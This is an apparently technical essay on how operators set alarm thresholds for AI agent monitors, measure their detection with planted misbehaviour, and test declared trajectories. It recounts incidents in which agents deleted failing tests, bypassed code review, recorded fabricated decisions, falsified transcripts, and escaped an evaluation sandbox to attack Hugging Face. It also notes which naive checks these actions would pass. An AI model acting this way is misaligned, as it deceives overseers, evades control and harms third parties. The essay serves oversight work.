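AI companies already monitor their own agents in this way. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate model reads transcripts of what agents did and people review whatever it flags. Public figures on its accuracy are hard to find. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitoring misses in open-ended real use.

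OpenAI's automatic reviewer of Codex's requests, described earlier, provides a figure closer to a false-alarm rate. It can have wrongly denied at most 0.9% of real requests. An honest run that made ten independent requests would therefore have up to a 9% chance of at least one wrong denial. An operator can't assume the same rate for the migration and will have to measure it.

### Choosing the alarm level

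The limit set by review capacity is easy to calculate. This example assumes that all 10,000 runs resemble the migration, at 20 seconds per call, and that the monitor uses the CUSUM described earlier. The delays below are for a rise in the off-plan rate from 5% to 15%.

| CUSUM threshold | False alarms per day | Average time from drift to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6 | 4 | 47 minutes |
| 8.0 | 50 | 35 minutes |
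| 6.3 | 240 | 27 minutes |
| 5.0 | 900 | 21 minutes |

If four reviewers can together handle 100 alarms a day, they can keep up at a threshold of 8.0 but not at 6.3. The lower threshold raises each alarm eight minutes sooner, but it leaves 140 alarms unread every day. After a week the queue holds 980 alarms, and a new one waits almost ten days to be read.

The operator shouldn't plan to use all of the capacity either, since alarms arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and the team works like a single reviewer around the clock, the average time from alarm to verdict is 1/(μ − λ) days, a standard result from queueing theory, where μ is the number of alarms the team can handle per day and λ is the number that arrive per day. With μ = 100, the average is 29 minutes at 50 alarms a day, 2.4 hours at 90 and a full day at 99.

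(If 2% of runs were bad, the 120 true alarms alone would overwhelm this team. The remedy then would be to stop using the agent, since a higher threshold would only hide the problem.)

The harm that review can still prevent also matters. Let C be the cost of reviewing a false alarm, B the harm prevented by reviewing a true one, and p the probability that the run is bad. Review is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C. By Bayes' rule, the odds p/(1 − p) equal the original odds π/(1 − π) times L, the number of times more probable the evidence is in a bad run than in an honest one. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when

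L > (1 − π)/π × C/B.

Suppose a review costs $20, catching a theft in time prevents $100,000 of harm, and one run in 10,000 is bad. L then only has to exceed 2. If just one alarm in 168 is true, reviewers spend about $3,400 for each theft they stop, so reviewing alarms can be worthwhile even when few of them are true.

L has to be higher if the reviewer opens the alarm after the records have gone. If a late discovery prevents only $1,000 of harm, by letting the company warn its customers sooner, L has to exceed 200. Delay makes weak evidence much less useful, which is another reason to keep the queue short.

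An operator can start with the level at which an alarm is worth reviewing, and raise it if reviewers get more alarms than they can handle. When several alarms are waiting, reviewers should open those with the largest p × B first. A moderate rise in off-plan calls during phase 5, when the agent is moving customer records, would usually come before a larger rise in phase 2, when it is only creating empty tables. A run still in progress should come before one that has finished, because its B is higher.

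### Log, ask, pause or stop

An alarm needn't end a run. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that detection can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. For the migration, four responses seem enough:

| Response | When to use it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Log | An off-plan call leaves the running sum below its threshold | The run continues, and the call stays on record for anyone who reads the run later |
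| Ask | Evidence is missing or unclear, for example because a server doesn't answer a count query | The monitor queries the server again, then asks the operator |
| Pause | A checkpoint fails, or the running sum passes its threshold | The harness holds the next call until a person decides |
| Stop | A person confirms misbehaviour, or the agent attempts a prohibited action | The harness ends the run and withdraws the agent's access |

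If a flagged run continues while it awaits review, the company risks further harm. With a one in 168 chance of a $100,000 theft, the expected loss is about $600. If the harness pauses the run instead, a legitimate migration is delayed by perhaps an hour, which might cost $50. In the copying phases, the operator should therefore pause a flagged run before reviewing it, but might let the run continue in phase 2, where little can go wrong.

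Stopping is fairly safe up to the end of phase 7, because the old database is intact and the company's applications still use it. In phase 8, a stop could leave one application on the new database and two on the old one. Before call 1, the operator should write down how to return all three to the old database, and test those instructions in a rehearsal.

### Silent operation

At first, a new monitor should only score each run and record when it would have raised an alarm. The harness still blocks prohibited actions during this time. Reviewers then read the runs the monitor would have flagged.

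With 10,000 runs a day, this quickly gives a usable estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 0.5%, one day produces about 50 alarms, give or take 14. A company with fifty migrations a day would see about one alarm every four days and would need months to reach the same precision. If n honest runs produce no alarms, the false-alarm rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 honest runs without an alarm.

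An operator learns very little about missed misbehaviour from silent operation. If one run in 10,000 is bad and the monitor catches 60% of the bad runs, a reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged runs has a 96% chance of finding nothing. The operator therefore has to plant misbehaviour to measure how much of it the monitor catches.

### Planted deviations of known size

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for covert misbehaviour, shows how to do this on a large scale in *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). It took real programming sessions and had a language model insert five kinds of failure, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions, each with an intended severity from 1 to 10. A filter removed implausible results, and sixteen models scored the remaining 2,904 sessions.

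The models' severity scores differed even when they detected the same behaviour. In one session, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process, making changes that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8, but GPT-5.5 gave the session 7, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2. With an alarm level of 7, only GPT-5.5's score would have raised an alarm. In another session, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. GPT-5.4 Nano gave this session 8, while the reference score was 2. An operator who replaces the model behind a monitor therefore has to set the alarm level again.

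Averaging scores from different companies' models worked better than asking one model several times, because repeated answers from one model share its bias. The best single judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference, and the best group of three reached 0.92. Scoring one session cost about $0.04 with a cheap judge and $0.89 with a strong group of three, so scoring 10,000 sessions a day would cost between $400 and $8,900 daily.

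The reference scores also came from language models, although they matched the researchers' judgement in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand. Each judge was told which kind of failure to look for, which makes the task easier than in deployment. Apollo Research measured how well the models graded severity but did not report false-alarm rates. Failures to follow instructions were the hardest for most models to score. A declaration might help most with these failures, because it turns some instructions into limits that code can check.

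For the migration, the operator could add off-plan calls to the logs of honest rehearsals, at rates of 10%, 15% and 30%, starting in different phases. Edited logs are easy to produce, but they don't show how an agent would have continued after the added calls. To observe that, the operator could do a smaller number of live runs on a copy of the database, with an agent instructed to misbehave. If the monitor detects 60% of 100 runs with planted misbehaviour, the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 50% to 70%. With 400 runs, the interval narrows to about 55% to 65%.

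Some of the planted runs should include concealment, because testing only on open misconduct would make the monitor look better than it is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both deception and going beyond the task. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 labelled agent transcripts on software and research tasks and offers realistic material for such tests.

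The operator needs to repeat the tests for each new model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so a detection rate measured on last year's agent may overstate the rate for this year's.

### The same monitor with and without the declaration

None of these tests shows whether the declaration itself helps. That takes the comparison suggested earlier, of one monitor on the same runs with and without the declaration. An operator could set it up as follows:

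1. Collect honest runs and planted runs, and give the monitor the request, the log and the company's standing prohibitions in both conditions.
2. In one condition, add the declaration.
3. Use one set of honest runs to choose an alarm level for each condition that gives the same false-alarm rate, such as 0.5%. Confirm both rates on a separate set.
4. Compare how many planted deviations each condition catches, and how soon.

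Step 3 is essential because a monitor with a declaration has more reasons to raise an alarm, so it could easily catch more misbehaviour just by flagging more runs. The prohibitions must also be the same in both conditions. Otherwise a rule against outside storage, which needs no declared trajectory, could account for the whole improvement.

Both conditions use the same runs, so any difference in detection comes from runs that are caught in one condition and missed in the other. Suppose that in 400 runs with planted misbehaviour, 60 are caught only with the declaration and 30 only without it. The declaration then raises the detection rate by 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 12 points.

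The choice of planted runs could decide the result. Copying records in phase 8 contradicts the declaration but fits the request, so runs of this type favour a monitor that sees the declaration. The declared "backup" to outside storage might favour a monitor that doesn't see it, because one that does could treat the backup as permitted. Results should be reported separately for each type of run. A third condition, using a declaration of similar length written for another task, would show whether the monitor benefits from the declaration's content or only from a reminder to look carefully.

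It isn't clear that anyone has run this comparison. Apollo Research's and Transluce's judges had no declared trajectory, and neither did the detector that Ning and colleagues tested. The experiment in *Intent Contracts* comes close, but both groups of agents declared their intent and differed only in whether a reviewer was present. It also measured how often agents misbehaved, not how often a monitor caught them at a fixed false-alarm rate. So the main practical argument for declared trajectories still lacks its most important test, which would need no new technology.

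### Claims an outsider could check

An operator may test its own monitor too leniently. As a remedy, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside an AI company and try to verify or falsify its safety claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a first pilot, which places six people inside OpenAI for four months.

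monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply this approach to monitors. They propose six claims about detection, and leave out measures that contain the damage. Three of the claims carry over directly to declared trajectories.

The coverage claim is that monitors operate everywhere the company uses agents internally. Gaps in coverage lower detection proportionally, so a monitor that catches 60% of misbehaviour in the runs it covers, but covers only 80% of runs, catches 48% overall. Anthropic's experience shows how easily gaps arise. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts led Anthropic to three incidents, and a wider scan found a fourth, from January 2026.

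The capability claim is that monitors would detect a "rogue internal deployment", in which an AI system runs inside the company without being subject to its safeguards. Planted deviations can test this claim, but only if the company commits to specific numbers. For the migration, a falsifiable claim would be that if the off-plan rate rises to 15% at call 151, the monitor raises an alarm before call 300 in at least half of runs, with false alarms in at most 0.5% of honest runs.

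The trust claim, that the monitors are trusted, is harder to establish because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. If the agent runs on the same model and that model is inclined to misbehave, the monitor might be too. Checkpoints that ordinary code evaluates avoid this problem, which is a good reason to write as much of a declaration as possible in that form.

### Replaying incidents from 2026

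Another way to test a declaration is to ask what effect it would have had in a real incident. The table covers two incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and three programming sessions from Transluce's study. The author inferred the verdicts from the published accounts.

| What the agent did | Checkpoint that would have failed | Similar checkpoint that would have passed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | The internal package service contacted only approved package sources | The agent's own machine contacted only the package service |
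| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system | The network log shows only the listed test machines | The agent reports that it attacked only its assigned target |
| An agent removed a review requirement, merged its code and restored the requirement | Someone other than the agent approved each merged change | The review settings are the same as at the start |
| An agent received sixteen empty replies from a broken question tool and recorded decisions the user had never made | Each recorded decision matches a reply in the harness's log | The file of decisions is complete |
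| An agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert | Every test from before the task still exists | All remaining tests pass |

An operator in a hurry could easily write any of the five checkpoints in the last column, and all of them would have produced a clean record. In the Claude case, even the better checkpoint works only if the operator listed the test machines by address. If the declaration had allowed internet access in general, no check would have failed.

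The published record of the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, is detailed enough to examine closely. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in isolated environments but could install software through a shared internal package service. On July 8, they used that service to reach the internet. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19.

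A checkpoint on the package service's outgoing connections would have failed on July 8, three days before the compromise began. But probably no one would have written it in advance. The service existed so that the agents' machines wouldn't need to contact the outside world, so the machines were the natural thing to watch. The need for such a checkpoint was clearer by late May, because a team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.

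The evidence would have had to come from the network rather than the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

METR also found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. A declaration that permits only success puts an honest agent in a difficult position too. Declarations should therefore include a way to fail, such as a checkpoint where the agent reports that the task can't be done and shows why.

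About 1,200 agents eventually joined the unauthorised message board, and some 700 took part in the attack. The clearest sign was that more than 50 supposedly isolated agents began doing the same undeclared thing within a few hours, and a monitor that scored each run separately would have missed it. When many runs are in progress, the operator should also count how many fail the same checkpoint on the same day. Fifty such failures suggest a common cause rather than separate accidents. The cause could be anything from a badly written checkpoint to agents working together.

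Better detection alone might not have been enough. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents using the package service as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, after a further alert, but resumed the evaluations on July 7. Probing a network can look normal in a test of hacking skills, so the staff had to judge how much was too much while the run was under way. A declaration that named the permitted targets and specified a pause after any contact with other machines would have settled the limit before the test began.
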